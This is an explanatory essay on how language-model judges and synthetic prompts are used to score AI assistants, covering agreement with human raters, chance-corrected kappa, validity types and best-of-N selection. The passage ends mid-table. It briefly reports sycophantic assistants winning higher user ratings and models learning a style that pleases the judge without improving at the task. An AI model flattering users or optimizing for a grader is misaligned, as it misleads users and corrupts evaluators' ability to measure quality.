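# Language-model judges and synthetic prompts as evidence of response quality

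## What does a benchmark with a model judge and synthetic prompts measure?

A benchmark of AI assistants is a fixed test that uses a set of prompts and a method of grading the answers to produce scores that can be compared across models. In many current benchmarks, one language model writes the prompts, the model under test answers them, and another model, the judge, grades the answers under written instructions. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) traces deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance back to benchmark scores of this general kind.

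A benchmark with a model judge and synthetic prompts measures how often one judge, given one set of instructions, accepts one model's answers to one set of prompts. The score is evidence that the answers are correct, or would help anyone, only under assumptions that need evidence of their own.

### From prompts to a score

A synthetic prompt is one that somebody made for the test, now usually with a language model, rather than one sent by a person who needed the answer. Whoever makes the prompts decides what the test covers, how hard it is and what tone the requests have. Each model under test then answers the same prompts, and the testers store the answers.

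The judge's instructions may include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following as typical criteria. The instructions may also include a reference answer to grade against. Two forms of grading are common. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a mark, or a pass or fail. A program then averages the verdicts.

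*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 judged two answers to an arithmetic question. The prompt asks for the total cost of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 wrote out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and gave the second assistant the win for a correct answer. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 itself gave when the researchers asked it the question alone. The verdict is defensible as a comparison, because $295 is closer to $280 than $115 is, but the judge was wrong to call the answer correct. The program that counts wins records only which assistant won, so someone who sees only the average can't tell whether a winning answer was correct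 or just better than the other one.

MT-Bench, the benchmark from the study that did most to establish the use of model judges, consists of 80 questions that the researchers wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scored the response to each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's published score was the mean over all 160 turns. The questions count as synthetic prompts even though people wrote them, because the researchers wrote them to test models and didn't need the answers themselves.

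Open-ended requests like this one are the reason for using a model judge. If a question has one short answer, a program can check the reply against a key. For longer texts, programs such as ROUGE and BLEU measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, but two good blog posts about Hawaii may share almost no wording. People can grade such answers, but that takes time and money. The older tests also missed a difference that users noticed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the base model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Alpaca-13B, the same model further trained to follow instructions, scored 48.1. On MT-Bench, they scored 2.61 and 4.53.

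The same study also showed that a judge's score can more than double with hardly any gain in measured knowledge. Training LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good dialogues can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

Each stage of the pipeline affects the score. The MT-Bench instruction for comparing two answers lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but does not define or weight them. The paper's stated limitations include combining such dimensions into a single score. For mathematics, the judge model wrote its own reference answers in a separate call, so a reference answer is not necessarily an independent standard.

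The results also depend on whether the judge compares answers in pairs or grades them one at a time. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 per prompt with ten models to 4,950 with a hundred. Single-answer grading needs only one verdict per answer, but it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to shift more when the judge model changes. A 6.4 from one judge is therefore not equivalent to a 6.4 from another. Averaging also hides differences between subjects. Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, had a win rate of 47.5% on the humanities questions and 18.0% on the mathematics questions. Its overall win rate depends on the benchmark having ten questions of each kind, and users may ask them in different proportions.

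### Four things that get called ground truth

Ground truth is the fact a score should measure, established independently of the judge. People who write about benchmarks use the term for at least four things: a checkable fact, an expert's assessment, a user's preference, and what happened to the user afterwards.

Factual accuracy, expert judgment, user approval and outcome can differ for a single answer, as in this invented case. A tenant asks an assistant how to get her deposit back. The assistant replies that her landlord is behaving badly, that the law gives him 30 days to pay, and that she should wait for the deadline and then threaten to sue. The 30-day figure is correct and easy to check. A housing lawyer would still mark the answer down because it omits that, in this jurisdiction, the 30 days begin only when the tenant has supplied a new address in writing. The tenant likes the answer,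 which takes her side, and gives it a thumbs-up. She then waits a month without supplying the address, so the 30 days never begin. If the landlord had chosen to pay in the first week anyway, the outcome would have been good even though the answer was no better. Even the outcome, which seems the most solid of the four measures, therefore depends on much besides the answer.

People sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that when people voted between two answers to a question with a definite solution, they picked the correct one 74% of the time. Two language models judged which answers were correct, and the analysis covered the 2,143 cases in which they agreed, so the figure includes some error from model judges. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a much smaller but more direct test, in which humans fact-checked 50 real conversations.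 Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained an error. In two cases, the user chose the response with the most errors. One user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda.

Experts and users also disagree. *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of over 12,000 votes on assistants that search the web, explicitly does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. In a check on 100 samples, three expert annotators agreed with the users' votes in 68% of the cases without a tie, compared with 50% expected by chance. This was enough to show that users were not voting at random, which was the purpose of the check, but the experts still disagreed with them in the other 32%.

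The gap between what users prefer and how answers affect them is perhaps the most awkward, because users cannot see those effects when they vote. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic assistant, which flatters and agrees, about 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The same research found that such answers can worsen people's judgment. Researchers need to look at more than ratings to study these effects. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes one method, in which participants receive feedback on their writing from assistants with different degrees of sycophancy, and researchers examine the revisions and the quality of the final text separately from what participants thought of the help.

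The label "ground truth" sometimes refers to something weaker than any of the four. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is unusually open about this. People supplied the reference labels for 15 of its benchmark's 54 directories. For the other 39, a model generated the labels and people calibrated them. The researchers argue that the alternative was no benchmark at all, and they acknowledge that "accuracy" on most of the suite means agreement with another model.

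Zheng and colleagues say they built MT-Bench to approximate what people like in an answer. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model had correctly answered a tenant's question about her deposit.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) illustrates unreliability with a New York schoolteacher whose effectiveness score from a statistical model rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, though his teaching probably hadn't changed that much. A model judge is unreliable in the same way if it passes an answer once and fails the same answer later.

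Repeating the measurement will not reveal a lack of validity. A judge that passes every answer is perfectly consistent and measures nothing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into a test with two numbers. Write *J(x)* for the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and *Tx* for the same text after an edit. Then:

- *S* is the probability that *J(x) = J(Tx)* when the edit leaves the correct verdict as it was, for instance a change of register;
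- *R* is the probability that *J(x) ≠ J(Tx)* when the edit changes the correct verdict.

A good judge needs both to be high. A judge that passes everything has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. Neither number constrains the other, so no amount of evidence about *S* can establish *R*. The researchers measured both on scientific claims that may overreach their evidence. An edit that should change the verdict might turn a claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin into a claim that it improves performance in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. Across seven judges and four domains, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319, so the judges kept their verdicts in about two thirds of the cases where they should have changed them. Overclaiming in science is narrow and subtle, and judges may respond better to a plain factual error in a chat answer, but high consistency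 can't show whether they do.

Social scientists have long split validity into several types because one kind of evidence is rarely enough. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, applies the seven types that Jacobs and Wallach set out to language-model judges. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of validity | What it requires | Example from grading a chatbot |
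|---|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible | An assistant that only repeats the user's question should not come top |
| Content | The scores cover all relevant aspects of the quality, and only those | A rubric for "helpfulness" that lists tone and layout but omits accuracy falls short |
| Convergent | The scores agree with other measures of the same quality that have already proved valid | The judge ranks ten assistants in much the same order as trained raters do |
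| Discriminant | The scores follow measures of other qualities only as far as the qualities are related | Marks for accuracy should not rise just because the prose becomes smoother |
| Predictive | The scores predict relevant facts that did not go into them | Users of the higher-scoring assistant less often have to ask the same thing again |
| Hypothesis | The scores bear out what people have good reason to believe about the quality | Assistants with access to a manual score higher on questions about its contents |
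| Consequential | The effects of using the scores are acceptable | Developers who chase the score should not end up with padded answers |

Validity in this scheme is a matter of degree, and it depends on how the instrument is used as well as on the instrument itself. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply the same types of validity to generative AI and stress that testers have to examine validity again in every new context. If a judge has done well on holiday recommendations, testers still have to check it on tax questions. Wallach and colleagues also explain that a helpfulness score is harder to check than a tape measure's reading, because helpfulness is an abstract concept with no universally agreed labels to compare the score with. Testers first have to define the concept explicitly, so that people can dispute the definition separately from whether the judge applies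 it.

### What the use of judges takes for granted

Chehbouni and colleagues examined the reasons researchers gave for using model judges in commonly cited papers on the subject, and identified four assumptions: that judges can stand in for human raters, are capable evaluators, make grading scalable, and are cost-effective.

The claim that judges can stand in for people rests mainly on convergent validity. Zheng and colleagues, for example, reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters over 80% of the time. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may be a poor standard. Their example is SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human marks for fluency and other qualities. The original raters worked from a definition of fluency, judged five summaries side by side and used a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies that validated judges against these marks gave the judges different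 definitions or none, and scales that ran to 3, 10 or 100. Even if the two sets of marks correlate, it is hard to say what the correlation measures.

Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which model judges followed their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, or confused fluency with relevance. Zheng and colleagues had already found that verdicts shifted with the order or length of the answers. These findings count against the belief that language models' general skill makes them capable judges, for example that a model that can translate can probably tell a good translation from a bad one. The explanations that judges write are also weak evidence of skill, because researchers have mostly checked whether they are coherent and seldom whether they reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

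Because model judges work at scale, developers now use them in training as well as testing. The judges generate data, give feedback to a model in training and grade the finished product, so a model can get better at satisfying the judge without getting better at the task. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers once also praised Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, for its low cost, and that the quality of its data later declined. They also consider the lost income of human annotators and the energy that large models consume, neither of which appears on the bill for a benchmark.

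For someone reading a score, the assumptions about human raters and about capability matter most, because without them the score has no clear meaning. An expensive judge would be poor value, but that wouldn't change what the score means. The paper's evidence is a qualitative review, which the paper calls "not exhaustive". The review makes a good case that support for the assumptions is missing in several places, but it does not establish how large the resulting errors are in any particular benchmark.

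### Two inferences

Using a benchmark score to support a claim about an assistant requires two inferences. The first is that the judge's verdicts reflect the quality of the answers, which needs to be checked by comparing the verdicts with some ground truth on the same answers. The second is that the quality of answers to the test prompts reflects their quality in use, which needs evidence that the prompts resemble what people ask or that the ranking of assistants holds with real users.

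Evidence that the judge is accurate doesn't show that the prompts represent what users ask for, or vice versa. If the judge never erred but every prompt were a logic riddle, the score would exactly measure a skill that few users want. With prompts taken from users' own requests and a judge that rewards length, the benchmark would test the right tasks but rank the assistants by how long their responses are.

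Caban expresses a related idea as a formula for tests of AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps: *V*total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃, where the factors are the validity of the tasks, of the simulated users and of the judging. Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would leave at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, less than half of the valid signal, even though no single loss looks disastrous. The formula should be treated only as a heuristic, which is how Caban presents it. It assumes that the losses are independent, and Caban could not put a number on the judging factor for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper.

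In the same paper, Caban also notes that raters who all look at the same distorted material can agree perfectly, but their agreement confirms only that they saw the same thing. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks, which found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one of them. A second rater who applied the same pass mark would have agreed with the first, even though the agent had not booked a flight.

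In a final, invented example, assistants A and B answer the same 500 synthetic prompts. A judge uses a short rubric to accept or reject each answer separately. It grades every answer twice, and an answer it accepts only once counts as half. The judge accepts 66.0% of A's answers (330) and 65.5% of B's (327.5), so A places higher in the published ranking. Is A the better assistant?

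## What does agreement with human raters show?

The makers of a benchmark usually defend its judge by showing that people agree with it. For assistants A and B, people would grade some of the answers the judge graded, and the makers would report how often the verdicts matched. This rate is harder to interpret than it sounds, because the treatment of ties alone can change it by 20 percentage points, and a judge with a high rate can still rank two similar assistants in the wrong order.

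### The 2023 figure of over 80%

The best-known agreement rate comes from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues collected answers to its 80 questions from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to the base model LLaMA-13B. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and paid them about $35 an hour. Each person compared pairs of answers to at least 20 questions, and together they cast around 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues call these raters experts because they considered them more skilled than average crowd workers. GPT-4 compared the same answers, with each pair presented in both orders.

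The researchers defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it in two ways. One calculation kept every verdict and counted GPT-4's as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. The other kept only the cases with a clear winner on both sides. These are the results for the first turn of each conversation:

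| | All verdicts | Clear winners only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human rater | 66% | 85% |
| Two human raters | 63% | 81% |
| Two raters who guess | 33% | 50% |

The well-known "over 80%" figure counts only verdicts with a clear winner. It is based on 859 votes, while the 66% is based on 1,343, so the higher figure leaves out over a third of the votes. It also hides differences between judges. Claude-v1 agreed with people on 54% of all verdicts, compared with GPT-4's 66%, but both judges agreed with people on 85% of verdicts with a clear winner.

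Agreement also depends on which models are compared. When only votes with a clear winner were counted, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. A benchmark that compares GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B contains many easy comparisons, while one that compares closely matched models might contain few.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, they were shown its explanation on the website and asked whether it was reasonable. They said it was in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. It may also mean that many votes were not firmly held, or that a fluent explanation is persuasive whether or not it is right. GPT-4's explanation of its verdict on the price of the books was fluent but contained an incorrect sum.

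### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often without paying any attention to quality. Suppose that each of them picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both pick the longer answer in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both pick the shorter one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone produces 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

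Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. If the two raters agree on 80% of the pairs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. If the raters had each picked the longer answer only half of the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

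Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If people accept 90% of an assistant's answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

Using MT-Bench's figures for guessing as the chance rates gives a kappa of 0.70 for GPT-4's 85% agreement and 0.49 for its 66% agreement, so correcting for chance does not close the gap between the two calculations. These conversions are rough because they assume that raters use all verdicts equally often.

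Kappa corrects for agreement that comes from general rating habits, but not for agreement that comes from making the same mistakes on the same answers. If a judge and a rater both accept the same confidently stated falsehoods, their kappa goes up. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), one of the broadest comparisons of model judges with people, lists this as a limitation.

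"LLMs instead of Human Judges?" tested how well 11 models could reproduce the human ratings in 20 existing datasets, which contain over 70,000 items. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had an average kappa of 0.28 on the datasets with categorical ratings and an average rank correlation of 0.50 on those with graded ratings. Its kappa varied widely, from 0.84 on one set of instruction-following comparisons to 0.01 on a set of medical safety ratings and −0.24 on one set of conversations rated for safety.

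Some of the low values come from tasks on which people also disagree. The researchers estimated a ceiling for several datasets by measuring how well single raters matched the pooled human ratings, and for those safety conversations the ceiling was only 0.27. Other low values clearly reflect poor judging, such as GPT-4o's score of 0.05 on the categories in a set of chat replies where the human ceiling was 0.58. GPT-4o scored 0.72 on whether summaries were faithful to their source, close to the ceiling of 0.74.

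Two of the study's other results bear directly on benchmarks of assistants. On graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that this may be because both non-experts and models rely on surface features. Every model also agreed with people more when judging human-written text than machine-written text, and benchmarks of assistants contain only machine-written text.

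The judges in that study date from 2024, and stronger ones have replaced them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, on 650 questions with six answers each. Without using human labels, it measured how often a judge's verdict on a pair of answers changed when their order was reversed. When the six answers came from models of very different strength, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 7.2% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3%. When all six came from one capable model, these rates rose to 25.0% and 43.6%.

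A judge that contradicts itself on a pair must be wrong at least once, so these figures put an upper limit on its accuracy. They don't measure how often its consistent verdicts are right. Newer judges do well when two answers differ in quality and much worse when they are similar, the same pattern that MT-Bench found in 2023.

### From single answers to whole systems

A judge that is poor on single answers can still rank systems well, because random errors cancel in an average. In an invented case, people prefer assistant C to assistant D on 80% of prompts, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of them. If *p* is C's true win rate and *e* is the judge's error rate, the judge reports a win rate of

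*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = 0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − 0.5).

For C, the reported win rate is 62%. The judge has reduced C's lead over 50% from 30 points to 12, but that is still far too large to be due to chance over 500 prompts, so the judge still ranks C above D. If C's true win rate were instead 51%, the reported rate would be 50.4%. Chance variation over 500 prompts is about two points in either direction, so the judge would rank D first in more than four out of ten such tests.

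More prompts would eventually show whether C or D is better if the errors were random, but they make things worse if the errors favour one side. If D writes longer answers and this moves one verdict in a hundred from C to D, the expected win rate for C is 49.4%, and a larger test is more likely to rank D first.

Both sides of the debate about judges can cite good evidence. Zheng and colleagues found that their models had similar win rates under GPT-4 and human raters, although the two disagreed on a third of the individual verdicts. The models differed widely in quality. Two later papers compared the rankings from automatic benchmarks with those from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) reported a rank correlation of 0.98, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*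 (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reported 98.6%.

A judge can have a correlation this high and still misorder many neighbouring systems. Suppose it ranks 20 systems but swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the list. All ten of these pairs are in the wrong order, yet the rank correlation with the human ranking is still 1 − (6 × 20) / (20 × 399) = 0.985. Someone could rely on this judge to choose between the best and worst systems, but not between A and B, which are half a point apart.

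### Picking the best of several answers

Developers also use judges to choose among answers. In best-of-*N* selection, a model writes several answers to one prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A good average doesn't help here, because each choice depends on how the judge ranks those few answers.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a much weaker correlation between judge scores and reference scores within a prompt than across all answers. The study took 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers from fairly similar models, and had GPT-5 score every answer separately from 0 to 100. The correlation with stored reference scores for the same answers was 0.47 across all answers, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 within a prompt.

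To express what this means for a choice, Landesberg calculated the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference score of the answers picked that way. Recovery is 0% for random picking and 100% for perfect picking. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

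The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model, and others got poor ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A judge can have a respectable correlation if it gives low scores to prompts that every model answered poorly, but that doesn't help to choose between four answers to the same prompt.

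Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In one of the paper's examples, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74, even though the best answer is much better than the others.

Asking a judge to compare answers directly is worth trying, but it doesn't reliably work better than scoring them separately. In one test on 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 rated 59.8% of the pairs as ties when it scored the answers separately and 3.9% when it compared them, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer. In a stricter test that used four answers and accounted for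 all of the judge's output, comparing every pair did worse than scoring the answers separately.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, did much better. On a sample of 500 prompts, its correlation with the reference scores was 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and its recovery was 69.4%. The same figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were 0.47, 0.27 and 23.8%. All five judges in this test correlated less closely with the reference within prompts than overall. Landesberg takes the reference scores as given and describes them as proxies for quality, so these figures measure each judge's agreement with those scores, not with human votes.

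A validation study that includes some obviously terrible answers will also make almost any judge look good. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to every prompt, the main judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but its ability to tell the similar answers apart did not change.

Landesberg doesn't claim that this invalidates leaderboards, and says that overall agreement can be the right measure for ranking systems. The mistake is to assume that evidence for one use also supports another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows in a small experiment that this applies even to a simple pass mark. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points, and was right on 95.3% of the individual points. With a pass mark of six points, it passed or failed 10.0% of the answers wrongly, because a single error near the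 pass mark can change the result.

### What Chatbot Arena votes record

When a benchmark's makers report a correlation with Chatbot Arena, they treat Arena's ranking as correct. Arena has strengths as a standard because thousands of visitors ask whatever they like and vote on pairs of answers before learning which models wrote them.

Arena asks visitors which of two answers they prefer. Visitors do not have to check any facts, and a vote for the more agreeable of two wrong answers counts the same as any other. The earlier evidence showed that, on questions with a definite solution, people who vote this way pick the correct answer only about three quarters of the time. A judge that matches Arena perfectly can predict its visitors' votes, but a hospital or a law firm would need separate evidence that those votes reflect what its own staff need.

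The ranking also depends on which companies can enter models, and how often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result, even if every vote is honest. If a company enters ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each rating by about 10 points up or down, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. A rival that enters only one version doesn't have its rating inflated this way. An automatic benchmark that agrees closely with the resulting ranking has therefore partly reproduced the effect of private testing, and a benchmark that disagrees may be closer to how voters would have ranked the models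 on equal terms.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Human ratings made for research have problems too, most commonly vague criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation, which found that researchers defined criteria inconsistently or not at all and gave raters unclear instructions.

Studies that used the SummEval summaries have defined fluency differently. The original raters judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. A later study's prompt added spelling, punctuation and word choice to the criteria. Another prompt repeated the original definition but called the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which Chehbouni and colleagues point out is a disorder of speech. A third prompt was about which summary was more fluent "relative to the passage", which makes fluency depend on the source text. A low correlation between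 a judge's scores and the human ratings might therefore mean only that the judge correctly assessed a different quality.

Raters can disagree even when their instructions are clear. Two birthday poems may both be good answers to the same request, and a joke may be offensive in one setting and harmless in another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what happens when researchers make raters choose one option anyway and then treat the majority's choice as correct. In the final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they use "rating indeterminacy" to describe cases with more than one reasonable rating.

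A forced choice discards information. If ten people all label a comment "not toxic", the recorded votes are the same whether they were all sure or all thought "toxic" was equally reasonable and picked the milder option. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, nobody can recover from such votes the set of options they found reasonable, unless the available options cover every combination, for example by including "both are reasonable". If a judge picks "toxic" whenever both labels seem reasonable, it will appear wrong on every comment where the raters also found both reasonable but picked "not toxic", even though they would have accepted its answer.

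This can change which judge a team selects. The researchers compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity on a public collection of online comments. They measured how often each judge would make the same decision as people to allow or suppress a comment. To do this, they had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The usual method, counting matches with the majority, selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best judge if that share was 20% or less. At 30%, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people on 55% of the comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. This is the basis for the paper's headline claim that common methods can select a judge that performs 34% worse.

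The 34% is more an example of what can go wrong than an estimate of what usually does, because it depends on an assumed share that nobody had measured. Mistral Small's agreement with people ranges from 6% when that share is zero to 100% when it is 40%. This range suggests that the assumption mostly determined how many comments counted as toxic, and so whether a strict or a lenient judge looked better. The same judge can therefore look useless or perfect depending on how the raters would have answered a slightly different question.

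In the paper's simulations, a decision based on a single rating differed from the decision of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change the researchers tried.

### Is a judge as good as one more rater?

Defenders of model judges reasonably point out that people disagree with each other, so no judge could agree with all of them, and the fair comparison is with another person. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater slightly more often than a second human did. Benchmark designers who would have accepted one graduate student's rating of each answer seem to have little reason to reject GPT-4's.

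Feng and colleagues provide newer support for this view. They gave 50 of their questions to 20 graduate-level raters and found contradictory verdicts on 14.5% of the pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself less often, on 7.2% and 25.0% of pairs, while GPT-5-Chat did about as well as people on the easy set and worse on the hard one. The comparison somewhat favours the models because the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different raters, to stop people from remembering their first verdict. The human figures therefore include disagreements between two people, while the model figures include only each model's own inconsistency.

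With ties included, individual raters in MT-Bench agreed with the human majority 81% of the time and GPT-4 only 67%. This gap does not refute the defence, because it may be an artefact of the counting. Many of the majorities consisted of very few votes, including the rater's own. When two people vote and disagree, the scoring rule gives each of them half a point for agreeing with the "majority". Two raters agreed 63% of the time, so with two votes per comparison the rule alone would produce 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 81.5%. A fairer test would leave one rater out, form the majority from several others, and compare how often the rater and the judge agree with it.

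Agreement with human raters best supports using a language-model judge for a single verdict on a matter of taste. If a team wants a second opinion on which of two poems readers will like, and the judge has agreed with similar readers about similar poems, it may well serve as one more reader. On questions the judge could not have answered itself, agreement with a non-expert gives little reason to trust it, since both may be wrong for the same reason.

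A benchmark, however, uses the judge for every answer. A human study divides the work among many people, each with leanings of their own. One is too generous to long answers, another dislikes lists, and these leanings partly cancel. If σ is the typical size of a rater's leaning, τ the typical random error on one answer, *m* the number of raters and *n* the number of answers, the typical error of the average is about

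√(σ²/*m* + τ²/*n*).

With a single judge, *m* is 1, and adding prompts does not shrink the first term. Suppose that leanings typically shift the gap between two assistants by 5 percentage points. Fifty raters who share the work equally would reduce this to 5/√50, or about 0.7 points. One judge with a typical leaning would leave the full 5 points in the result, whether it graded 500 answers or 500,000. Agreement on single verdicts could be the same in both cases.

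The formula is too favorable to human raters because it assumes that their biases differ, when some are shared. If most raters prefer long or flattering responses, adding more raters won't remove the error, and a judge trained on their preferences may well learn it. Combining several model judges may bring only a small gain. When Feng and colleagues pooled the verdicts of three strong models, the rate of contradictions on the hard set was 24.5%, compared with 25.0% for the best single model.

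Zhu's experiment shows shared errors clearly because the science answers were built from known parts, so the correct verdicts were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5's total marks had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals, but its errors were almost all lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Of its 85 errors, 25 were on just five of the 130 checklist lines. The judge misread these same lines across many answers, whereas a different human marker might have misread different ones.

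Leniency of this kind raises everyone's score, but it need not change the ranking if it benefits all systems equally. For A and B, even a small difference in leniency could account for A's lead. Suppose each assistant gave 200 bad answers out of 500, and the judge accepted 12% of A's bad answers and 10.75% of B's. That difference of 1.25 percentage points would give A two and a half more accepted answers than B, which is A's entire lead.

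## Can a judge recognise a correct answer it could not have given?

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. An overall agreement rate can hide this if the judge can easily answer most of the test questions. When researchers separated the questions a judge could answer from those it couldn't, they found that judges without a reference answer graded the ones they couldn't answer poorly. Newer models that reason at length can answer many more questions, so they make this mistake on fewer of them, but a judge still needs outside help, such as a reference answer, on questions it can't answer.

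### The finance questions

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. In the current version, from April 2026, financial professionals wrote 160 questions, in 80 two-turn conversations, and a full worked answer to each question. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean and check. Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, producing 1,200 answers. Three people graded each answer. They had the worked answer, could consult any source except a chatbot, and had to fail an answer if any part of it was wrong.

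One question is about telephones on a two-year lease that starts on 1 April 2023. The company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease, and the user wants to know how the lease affects the accounts for 2023. The worked answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which gives $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months to December. A judge that counts only what the company paid in 2023 as the expense would accept an answer of $3,000 and reject the correct one.

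The professionals were sometimes unsure. In the data released with *No Free Labels*, for example, one marked GPT-4o's explanation of deferred tax "correct" and two marked it "not sure". All three gave the same firm verdict on 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped the 14% on which there was no consensus or most graders were unsure, so the results cover only answers on which the experts reached a verdict.

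Five of the models then graded the answers as judges. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts, as Cohen's kappa, when it graded one answer at a time. In each cell, the first number is for questions the judge had itself answered correctly, and the second is for questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | No reference | Reference written by the judge | Reference written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
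| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.16 | 0.52 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.69 |
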